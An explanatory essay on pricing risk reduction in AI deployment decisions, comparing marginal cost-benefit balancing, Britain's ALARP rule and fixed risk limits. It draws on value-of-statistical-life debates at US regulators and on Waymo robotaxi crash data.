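# Putting a Price on Risk Reduction in AI Deployment Decisions

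## Three ways to decide how much safety is enough

Any company that releases an AI product has to decide how much safety work to do, whether the product is a chatbot, a driverless taxi or a model that can answer questions about dangerous viruses. Engineers can nearly always add another safeguard, such as more testing, a stricter filter or a person who reviews difficult cases, but at some point the company stops adding them and releases the product. Regulators of roads, factories and nuclear plants have faced similar decisions for decades and have developed explicit methods for making them. A company can add safeguards until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. It can follow a British rule that makes the same comparison but gives extra weight to safety. Or it can meet a fixed limit on risk, whatever the cost.

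Safeguards cost money, but they also take time and make products less useful. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it had held back its model Mythos for four months for safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that restrictions the company had put on ChatGPT out of concern for mental health made it "less useful/enjoyable" to many users who had no such problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Safeguards can also use computing power, which is scarce. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory with a committed stock of computing power, where any extra for safety has to come from customers, who then get worse service, or from research into more capable models, which is then delayed.

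No set of safeguards brings the risk to zero. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *ALARP "at a glance"* that only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that trying to eliminate risk can waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. The risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are working is the residual risk, and it can be large. In one of Gan's scenarios, a laboratory that would run a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed reduces this to 14 percent, within the baseline budget, by moving computing power from serving customers to safety work early.

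Residual risk is partly the company's own choice. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. A company that accepts this still needs a rule for deciding how much safety is enough.

### Expected loss and the price of a small risk

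Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding the results gives the expected loss.

If a hypothetical product has 100 million users, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of dying because of it, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. Nobody can say in advance who will die, and the actual number in a given year may be seven or fourteen.

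To compare those deaths with the cost of a safeguard, the company needs to put a price on reducing the risk. The usual price is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the group's VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure what a particular person's life is worth or what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

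The price holds only for small risks. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $2,000 to avoid twice that risk. The assumption fails once the payment is a substantial part of the person's income. Economists infer the price mostly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The department's current value is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). At that price, removing the whole risk from the invented product would be worth $142 million a year, or $1.42 per user.

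### Why the next measure matters more than the total

Suppose the company is considering two safeguards. The first costs $20 million a year and halves the risk. It averts five deaths a year, which at $14.2 million each is worth $71 million. The second, added to the first, averts one more death and costs $30 million.

Marginal cost-benefit balancing means adding safety measures until the next one costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The first measure's benefit is well above its cost. The second would cost $30 million for a benefit of $14.2 million, so the company stops after the first, leaving five expected deaths a year.

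A large safety budget is poor evidence that a product is safe enough, because total spending does not show whether each measure is worth its cost. Together, the two measures cost $50 million and avert six deaths, a benefit valued at $85.2 million, so the package appears worthwhile. But the second measure costs $15.8 million more than its benefit is worth, which reduces the surplus from the first. A company can also spend $200 million a year on safety, more than any rival, and still miss the $20 million measure that would save five people.

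The case for stopping is easier to see if users bear the cost. The second measure then costs each of them 30 cents a year and lowers their individual risk of death by 1 in 100 million, a reduction they value at about 14 cents at the department's VSL. Strict balancing rules out buying safety for people that they would not buy for themselves. That is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that a value economists estimated mainly from American workers also applies to chatbot users.

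A safeguard's value also depends on the safeguards already in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws but that layering them can give much stronger protection. However, the layers overlap. Suppose the second measure prevents a fifth of the deaths that would otherwise happen. With the first measure in place, it prevents one of the five remaining deaths. On its own it would prevent two of ten, and its benefit would be $28.4 million, nearly enough to cover its cost. A company that tests each safeguard separately and adds up the results will therefore overstate the benefit of the whole set.

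A company can also use marginal reasoning to decide how widely to use AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that expands its use of AI only while the added productivity exceeds the added cost of security breaches and of defending against them. Under some conditions in the model, special defences against AI-related breaches are not yet worth buying. Defenders of balancing therefore have to accept that it can lead to buying no safeguards at all.

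### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law, following a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, presumes that a safeguard should be adopted. A company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, exceeding it by a wide margin. HSE explains that under standard cost-benefit analysis a company adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs, whereas under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless it can show gross disproportion. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly justified.

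Most real cases lie between those two, and the decision depends on how wide the margin is. Under the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft HSE document of which the pipeline operators' association UKOPA keeps a copy, a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". With a factor of 3, the ceiling for averting one death a year in the invented example is three times $14.2 million, or $42.6 million. The second measure costs $30 million, about 2.1 times its benefit, so the company must buy it.

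HSE admits in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that it has no formula for choosing a factor such as 3, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to weigh in setting it. It offers rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The users of a consumer product are members of the public, and 1 in 10 million is a low risk, which points to a factor of 2. That would put the ceiling at $28.4 million, and the company could turn down the $30 million measure that ALARP requires at a factor of 3, though both factors come from HSE's rules of thumb. The rule clearly favours safety, but how strongly is a matter of judgment, and the company and its regulator may well judge differently.

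### Risk limits

A risk limit is a stated level of probability and harm above which a company may not release a product, whatever its benefits. In the simplest case, the company compares an estimated risk score with a threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that may deploy an AI system because the system's estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. Such a score is useful only if someone can say which harm it measures, who would suffer it and over what period.

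Older industries have mostly set limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects these limits, which it calls risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year.

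Before the company takes either measure, the invented product's risk is 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the lower of those two nuclear figures. A limit set at that lower figure would therefore require neither measure, not even the first, which saves five people a year at $4 million each. This is because a limit on each person's risk ignores how many people face that risk. With a billion users, the product would comply even though it would be expected to kill 100 people a year.

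A limit on total deaths reverses the result. If the company may cause no more than four expected deaths a year, it has to buy both measures, even if the second costs $300 million instead of $30 million. Regulators set limits for groups as well as for individuals, but the group limits usually concern many deaths in a single event, so ten scattered deaths would not count towards them. Regulators also disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

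The advantage of a limit over the other methods is that the company sets it before knowing how much a delay would cost or how badly it will want to release, so it has less room to persuade itself later that the risk is acceptable. Partly for this reason, many industries combine a limit with ALARP. They set an upper level of risk that no benefit can excuse, and below that level the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate.

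### What each method must be given

None of these methods works without numbers, or at least without judgments that stand in for them.

| Input | Marginal balancing | ALARP | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Size of the harm | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Effect of the measure | Needed | Needed | Needed only if the product is over the limit |
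| Cost of the measure | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Price of the harm, such as the VSL | Needed | Needed for a calculation in money | Not needed |
| Further choice | None | Disproportion factor | The limit itself |

In the great majority of cases under ALARP, HSE's inspectors compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice and do no calculation. A new technology may have no recognised good practice to compare with, and the calculation then becomes one consideration among several. Both methods that weigh costs also have to account for timing, since a company often pays for a safeguard now and gets the benefit over years. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5 percent a year and future health benefits by an effective 1.5 percent, which favours safeguards with lasting effects. The invented example avoids this problem by counting everything per year.

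Fagan, Gong and Ulmer (2026), in *AI for the People*, set out a four-step procedure for organisations that adopt AI, which begins with listing the risks and ends with putting them into a cost-benefit analysis. Estimating the risks is harder than listing them. For the most advanced AI systems, Koessler and colleagues point out that past incidents are scarce, so companies have to rely on modelling and expert judgment. They advise that, until the estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not settle them. NIST notes that a risk nobody can measure may be high or low, so a missing estimate is no reason to assume the risk is low.

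Break-even analysis can show how much a poor estimate matters by working out how likely or how large a harm must be for a safeguard to pay for itself. The second measure breaks even at about 2.1 deaths averted a year. If each user's true risk were a little over 2 in 10 million rather than 1 in 10 million, and the measure still caught a fifth of the deaths that got past the first, strict balancing would approve it too. Few companies could tell those two risks apart before release. The difference between strict balancing and ALARP, a factor of 2 or 3, can therefore be smaller than the error in the probability that both use. Either risk would meet a limit of 1 in a million per user.

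Better data would narrow that error, but three objections would remain. The first is that a catastrophic tail, a very unlikely but very large harm, can dominate the expected loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the harm infinite. The second is incommensurability, the claim that no common scale can rank life against money. If so, the problem HSE likens to comparing "apples and pears" can't be solved by its remedy of converting both into dollars. The third is that people who learn that a company priced deaths before it released a product may punish it for doing the calculation, even if the calculation made the product safer.

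## How US regulators price a life, and when they stop

American regulators have put a monetary value on small risks of death for more than forty years. In 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped pricing the health benefits of cutting two common air pollutants, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) withdrew guidance that had set the value of a statistical life (VSL) for a child at twice that for an adult. An AI company that borrows a regulator's VSL faces the same disputes about whom the value applies to and how much certainty is needed to use it.

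### Wages, surveys and small risks

Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Economists compare jobs that need similar skills but have different death rates, and treat the difference in pay as compensation for the danger. Suppose two warehouse jobs are identical except that one pays $710 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-20,000 chance of death each year. The VSL is the extra pay divided by the extra risk: $710 ÷ (1/20,000) = $14.2 million. If 20,000 people worked in the riskier job, they would together earn an extra $14.2 million a year, and on average one more of them would die each year.

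Real jobs differ in more than their risk. Dangerous work also tends to be dirty or loud, and unless a study separates these factors, its estimate of the extra pay for danger will include pay for the dirt and noise. Workers may also misjudge the risk. The people who take the most dangerous jobs are probably those who mind danger least, so their extra pay may understate what everyone else would want.

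*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) describes two other sources: purchases, such as safer cars and bicycle helmets, and surveys that ask people what they would pay for a smaller risk. Surveys can cover people who earn no wages, including children (through their parents), but respondents don't actually have to pay, and their answers often change little with the size of the risk. Someone who offers $100 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and the same $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk implies a VSL of $1 million in the first case and $10 million in the second.

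The textbook model shows why the price holds only for small risks. A person has wealth w, a probability p of dying this year, and satisfaction u(w) from the money if alive (and, for simplicity, none if dead). Expected satisfaction is (1 − p) × u(w). The extra wealth that makes up for a slightly higher p, per unit of risk, is then

VSL = u(w) / [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

where u′(w) is the satisfaction from one more dollar. While p is tiny, (1 − p) hardly moves, so twice the risk commands about twice the price. As p approaches 1, the required payment grows without limit, and no sum compensates for certain death. In the other direction, removing a 1-in-2 chance of death at $14.2 million per statistical life would cost $7.1 million, which few people have.

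*Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024) suggests that economists at the Department of Homeland Security explain that the value of a statistical life (VSL) concerns low-probability events. The economist Charles Jones has applied the VSL to the risk of extinction, but the probability of extinction may not be that low.

The price also depends on income. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's satisfaction than to a poor person's, so the rich will pay more for the same safety. The Department of Transportation's figure rose 56 percent, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, mostly because of inflation and partly because real incomes grew. The department calculates each year's value by adjusting the 2012 figure for prices and real incomes, so the increase is not evidence that Americans have become more afraid of dying.

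Other official American figures are fairly close. EPA has recently used $12 million, and the White House budget office's range goes up to about $16 million in 2023 dollars. Reviews of market data have found a median of around $7 million, so the highest of these figures is about twice the lowest.

### EPA stops pricing dirty air

Until January 2026, EPA calculated the benefits of an air-pollution rule in three steps, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* explains. It modelled how much less pollution people would breathe, estimated how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and converted the result into dollars, using a value of a statistical life (VSL) for the deaths. For smaller rules, it simply multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average health benefit per ton.

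EPA used the shortcut in 2024 for proposed limits on new gas turbines, which generate electricity for the grid and for data centres. It based the risk of death on two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The two studies found different risks, so EPA published a low and a high estimate of the health benefits. The high estimate was up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

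The final rule of January 2026 came with no such figure. EPA said in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about fine particles and ozone. An average benefit per ton assigns the same value to a ton of pollution whether it drifts over a city or over empty land. Health effects are also harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, especially when pollution is below the legal limits. EPA said it would keep reporting emissions in tons and would resume using dollar values once it had enough confidence in the modelling. Its spokeswoman, Brigit Hirsch, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that leaving health effects unpriced did not mean ignoring them.

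The complaint about averages is fair, and some earlier administrations did assume that fine particles do no harm below a threshold. But Hubbell and Krupnick reply that expert panels have repeatedly backed the view that there is no threshold, and that EPA's software has long produced ranges as well as single estimates. Hubbell led the team that built that software, so he is defending his own work. Still, the ranges are public, which undercuts the charge that EPA hid its uncertainty.

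The uncertainty matters when the decision is close. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson, a researcher at Harvard, gives EPA's estimates for its 2024 limit on fine particles: in 2032 the limit would cost about $590 million, avert 2,000 or more deaths and bring benefits of over $22 billion. Break-even analysis needs only the cost, the number of deaths averted and a VSL. At $12 million per death, the limit pays for itself if it averts about 50 deaths, so EPA's estimate of deaths averted would have to be about forty times too high before the rule failed to break even. Robinson concludes that uncertain benefits should not count as zero, which is plainly right for this rule.

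EPA did not apply its new caution to costs. In the turbine analysis, it acknowledges that its cost estimates are uncertain too, yet it gives them in dollars and concludes that the rule will save between $33.8 million and $87.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate. Most of the saving comes from a looser limit for a type of large, efficient turbine. If companies build two of these every five years, total emissions of nitrogen oxides from 2027 to 2032 would be 765 tons lower than without the rule. If they build four, emissions would be 220 tons higher. The rule is estimated to save money in either case, but readers cannot tell whether it will make the air cleaner or dirtier. The savings also include thirty years of fuel for each turbine, while the emissions estimates stop at 2032.

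W. Kip Viscusi, the Vanderbilt economist who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told the Associated Press that the change would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". He called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". The first claim overstates the legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act mostly tells EPA to set limits by what protects health or by what technology can achieve. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider costs when it sets the national air-quality standards. The requirement to compare costs and benefits in dollars comes from presidential orders, which courts do not enforce. EPA could therefore leave the dollar value of health benefits out of its analysis without changing the legal basis of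 the turbine limits. It still made the final limits weaker than those it had proposed. Utility Dive reported that they were expected to cut nitrogen oxides by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the proposal.

Viscusi's argument about politics is stronger. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reported that EPA has since left health effects unpriced in other decisions, including weaker limits for waste incinerators and the repeal of tighter mercury rules for power plants. In September, EPA (2026) repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants and announced savings of up to $310 billion. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by Hubbell and two colleagues, estimated that the health benefits lost from that repeal alone are worth more than twice EPA's savings. It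 also projects 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the repeal combined with finished and planned rollbacks for cars. Like EPA's savings, these figures are projections, and they deserve wide margins because they span decades.

### The doubled value for children

In 2024, by contrast, CPSC had raised the VSL for children. Its draft guidance doubled the value in the main results, but the final version used the doubled value, $26 million, only for sensitivity analysis, in which economists repeat a calculation with a different assumption to see whether the answer changes.

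The commission withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026). Its first objection was that no other federal agency doubled the value for children. It also criticized the evidence for the doubling, which came from four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, about deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning. None of the surveys concerned the products that CPSC regulates, and some of the differences they found between adults and children could have been due to chance. The commission also objected that the value would halve overnight when a child turned 18, that courts might strike down rules based on such a novel method, and that the doubling looked like a way to make rules pass.

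Viscusi and Lisa Robinson, who both opposed EPA's change, supplied much of this criticism. Viscusi had told CPSC that there was "no sound rationale" for doubling, and wrote with the economist Thomas Kniesner that it would make undesirable rules look worthwhile. Robinson had co-written the research CPSC relied on, and warned that it was not strong enough to support the doubling. They held both agencies to the same standard, that a regulator should use the best-supported price whether or not it likes the resulting rules.

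Still, the commission's case is weaker than it looks. Sensitivity analyses are meant to test uncertain numbers, and publishing the results under both values is transparent. The evidence is too thin to show whether people value children's safety exactly twice as much as adults' or exactly the same, and wage studies can't settle the question because they cover adults at work. The arguments for a single value are that it is simple and hard to manipulate, and that people resent the alternatives. When EPA applied a lower value to people over 65 in 2003, the outcry was so strong that agencies have avoided a "senior discount" ever since.

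Some economists would price years of life instead. At a constant price per year, the death of a child with 75 years left would count ten times as much as the death of someone with seven and a half. Many people would accept some difference between those deaths, but a tenfold difference is a larger version of the senior discount.

### Whether money can measure a life

All of these critics accept that regulators should price small risks of death. The incommensurability objection is that regulators should not price them at all. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher, argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. In her view, money is a suitable measure for goods that we merely use, but we value people by respecting them, and no amount of the value we place on useful goods adds up to respect. Anderson also disputed that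 wages reveal how much workers value their lives. She argued that a worker who takes a dangerous job to support a family is meeting an obligation, so an economist who infers a price for the worker's life from the wage misdescribes the choice.

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling added a practical objection in *Priceless* (2004). Costs are already in dollars but many benefits are not, and whatever analysts cannot price tends to be left out of the total. They wanted regulators to look at deaths, illnesses and costs side by side, without converting them into one number.

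John Broome, a philosopher trained in economics, made a different argument in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Consider the invented AI product from the previous section, with 100 million users and ten expected deaths a year. Each user might accept $1.42 a year to bear the risk, or $142 million in all. But if the company had a list of the ten who will die, no sum would satisfy them. Broome held that the deaths are equally bad whether or not anyone has the list, so the $142 million measures the users' ignorance of who will die rather than the loss. The usual reply is that nobody has such a list, and that a rule letting the ten veto the product would also forbid roads and vaccines. This reply defends taking the risk, but it doesn't show that the ten have consented to die for $1.42, and defenders of the VSL should not claim that they have. Broome later developed a theory of how to compare lives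 in *Weighing Lives* (2004), so his objection was to this way of pricing them.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who headed the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, has defended the VSL for years, notably in *Valuing Life* (2014). His central reply is that the VSL is a price for risks, not people. He argues that everyone trades small risks for money or time, and that a government leaves people worse off in their own judgment when it makes them pay more for safety than they think it is worth. In the 2024 memo he signed with Houser, he partly conceded Anderson's point by telling economists that priced benefits alone should not decide whether a rule is justified, and that dignity and fairness may count without a price.

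Another reply is that every choice implies a price. An agency that requires a safeguard costing $5 million per death averted, and refuses one costing $50 million, has acted as if averting a death were worth something between the two. Anderson's defenders can answer that a price inferred afterwards does not show that anyone compared lives and money on one scale. A mother who takes a job abroad, for example, has not valued evenings with her children at an hourly rate. That seems right as an account of what people think, but it does not deal with inconsistency, which can only be found by working out the implied prices. If one agency stops requiring safeguards at $1 million per death averted and another at $100 million, moving $100 million from the second to the first would prevent about a hundred deaths and allow one.

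Ackerman and Heinzerling warned that unpriced benefits would drop out of analyses while costs stayed in, and this happened in the turbine analysis after EPA removed the price, as they had asked regulators to do. They can fairly answer that EPA also stopped estimating deaths and illnesses and kept only tons of emissions, from which, as Robinson notes, readers can learn almost nothing about health. Publishing "$590 million and at least 2,000 deaths averted" would have respected the objection to pricing lives, and most readers could have reached a view without a VSL.

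A count of deaths averted is not enough to judge a rule when the cost per death averted is close to what people would pay to prevent one. If a rule costs $10 million for each death it averts, someone has to decide whether that is too much, and a regulator that refuses to name a figure still decides when it adopts or rejects the rule. The argument that such decisions imply a price holds up well here, but working out that price also requires an estimate of deaths averted. EPA gave none for the turbine rule, so nobody can calculate the price it implies.

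Not everyone who distrusts these calculations wants stricter rules. In *TPPF Comments on Proposed Repeal of Power Plant GHG Regulations* (2025), the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged EPA to stop deriving "lives saved" by adding up statistical risks. The foundation objects to the addition itself, whereas Broome objected to the price because the statistics represent real deaths. A regulator that follows the foundation's advice loses the count of deaths as well as the price.

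A company that declines to price harms is likely to end up in the same position as EPA. Its accountants will know exactly how much engineers, computing power and lost customers cost. Unless someone is responsible for estimating deaths and injuries, in dollars or any other unit, decision-makers will have only figures that support doing less to reduce risk.

### Users abroad, children and bystanders

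A company that prices harms must choose which country's values to use if its AI product has users in both rich and poor countries, as many do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2025 review of the value of a statistical life covered 277 studies from 49 countries, and the values differ greatly between countries, largely because incomes do. In 1995, economists writing for the United Nations' climate panel valued deaths in rich countries many times more highly than deaths in poor ones, and India's government was among those that objected.

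The first safeguard for the invented product costs $20 million a year and averts five deaths. At the American VSL, its benefit is $71 million. If all the users lived in a country where incomes were a tenth of American incomes, and the VSL fell in proportion, the benefit would be $7.1 million and the safeguard would fail strict balancing.

The argument for the lower figure is that poorer users, if they had to pay for the safeguard, would rather spend the money on something else. This is a serious argument when users bear the cost through the product's price. When the company's shareholders bear it, users give up nothing, so there is no reason on these grounds to protect them less. The choice of VSL often makes no difference, because the company ships one version everywhere. If half the users are American, their half of the benefit, $35.5 million, already justifies the measure, and everyone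 else gets it too. The choice matters for safeguards that only poorer users need, such as testing a chatbot's refusals in Amharic or Bengali. A company that pays for such tests itself should use one value for all its users.

Doubling the VSL for children would make less difference than the dispute over it suggests. If every death averted by the invented product's second safeguard were a child's, doubling the American figure would raise the most the company should spend per death to $28.4 million, still less than the safeguard's $30 million cost. An ALARP disproportion factor of 2 gives the same ceiling. CPSC's withdrawal notice describes another way to favour children, which is to give them priority outside the calculation. Congress has done this by waiving the cost-benefit test for some product rules, most recently in Reese's Law, which covers the button batteries that small children swallow.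 An AI company could likewise price all deaths equally and adopt a separate minimum standard for users under 18, which would not depend on four surveys about illness.

The hardest case is a person who never chose the risk. The warehouse worker can quit, and gets an extra $710 a year for staying. Someone whom a criminal harms with a chatbot's help gets no premium and may never have used the product. For decades, EPA applied wage-based values to people breathing dirty air, so there is precedent for using the VSL here, but its main justification is weaker. Sunstein argues that people should not have to buy more safety than they want, which makes sense when the same people pay and benefit. When a company leaves out a chatbot safeguard, the company and its users save money, but the bystander bears the risk.

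Britain's rules of thumb do not settle how much extra weight to give risks to bystanders, who get nothing from the product, because HSE's factor for low risks to the public is lower than its factor for workers, even though workers are paid. But a company can estimate deaths among users and bystanders separately and show both figures to whoever approves the release. In a single total, a benefit to users would cancel out a bystander's death.

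## Pricing the crash deaths that robotaxis avert

If pricing works for any AI product, it should work for driverless taxis. Cars crash often enough for analysts to count the injuries and compare them with those from human drivers on the same streets. The Department of Transportation also routinely prices crash deaths, using a VSL of $14.2 million. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes far more data than its competitors.

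### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to *Safety Impact*, a page of crash statistics that Waymo updates regularly. They had about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

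The baseline is the average crash rate of all drivers in the same counties, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo's researchers started with police records of crashes on streets other than freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They then raised the human injury figures to account for the about 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

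The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and Waymo's software can do little to prevent another driver from running into the back of a stopped car.

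Waymo employees wrote the studies behind these figures, but journals have peer-reviewed the method, most recently for the first 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the company's own figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the self-driving cars rear-ended other vehicles 91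 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

The institute's results vary more by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. The institute's check also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

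Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo.

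### Why deaths take so many miles to count

Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. The "rule of three" shows why. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

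The American traffic death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.2, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. It could show the same for injuries in less than a million miles.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
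|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

The first two rates are Waymo's city baselines, while the death rate is national and includes freeways and country roads, so the comparison is rough.

Waymo has now passed 250 million miles, but its cars had been involved in three fatal crashes up to August 2026, according to Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed the records. The firm found no proof that Waymo caused any of the deaths. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused, the total may be zero, which would put the upper bound on the death rate at 3 per 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million. That is at the bottom of the human range, but the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting all three crashes over the roughly 300 million miles driven by August gives a rate of about 1 per 100 million,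 with an upper bound of about 2.6. The true rate could plausibly be a quarter of the human rate or double it.

The claim that robotaxis avert deaths therefore rests on injury data and the assumption that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. Some evidence supports that assumption. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that their software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure, a detached wheel. But Waymo has driven few freeway miles, and rare software failures might kill people without first causing many minor injuries.

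### What one more sensor is worth

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 60,000 miles a year, for a total of 600 million miles. Suppose too that human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and that the robotaxis cut this rate by 80 percent, about as much as Waymo has cut injury crashes. The fleet will then be involved in 1.44 deaths a year. If an extra sensor would prevent a quarter of them, or 0.36 deaths a year, the benefit at $14.2 million per death averted is $5.1 million a year, or $511 per car.

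A sensor that costs $3,000 and lasts five years costs $600 a year, ignoring interest. If only deaths are counted, the sensor fails strict balancing. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2 would raise the spending limit to $1,022 a year, so the sensor would be required.

Counting injuries changes the answer. At Waymo's current rates, the fleet would have about 400 injury crashes a year, six or seven of them serious or fatal. If the sensor also prevents a quarter of these, it averts about 99 lesser injuries and 1.3 serious ones, assuming one injured person per crash. The Department of Transportation values injuries as fractions of the VSL: 0.3 percent for a minor injury, 4.7 percent for a moderate one and 10.5 percent for a serious one. If all the lesser injuries are minor, preventing them adds $422 per car, and preventing the serious ones adds $194. Together with the averted deaths, the total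 benefit is about $1,130 per car, well above the sensor's $600 price.

That total depends heavily on how badly people are hurt. If 20 of the 99 lesser injuries are moderate rather than minor, the benefit rises to about $2,380 per car. If the sensor has no effect on rear-end collisions and all the lesser injuries are minor, it falls to about $920. Police records use a cruder severity scale than the department's, so a company would need medical data to choose between these figures. Collecting that data would be worthwhile, because injuries account for more of the benefit than deaths in two of these three estimates and are much easier to count.

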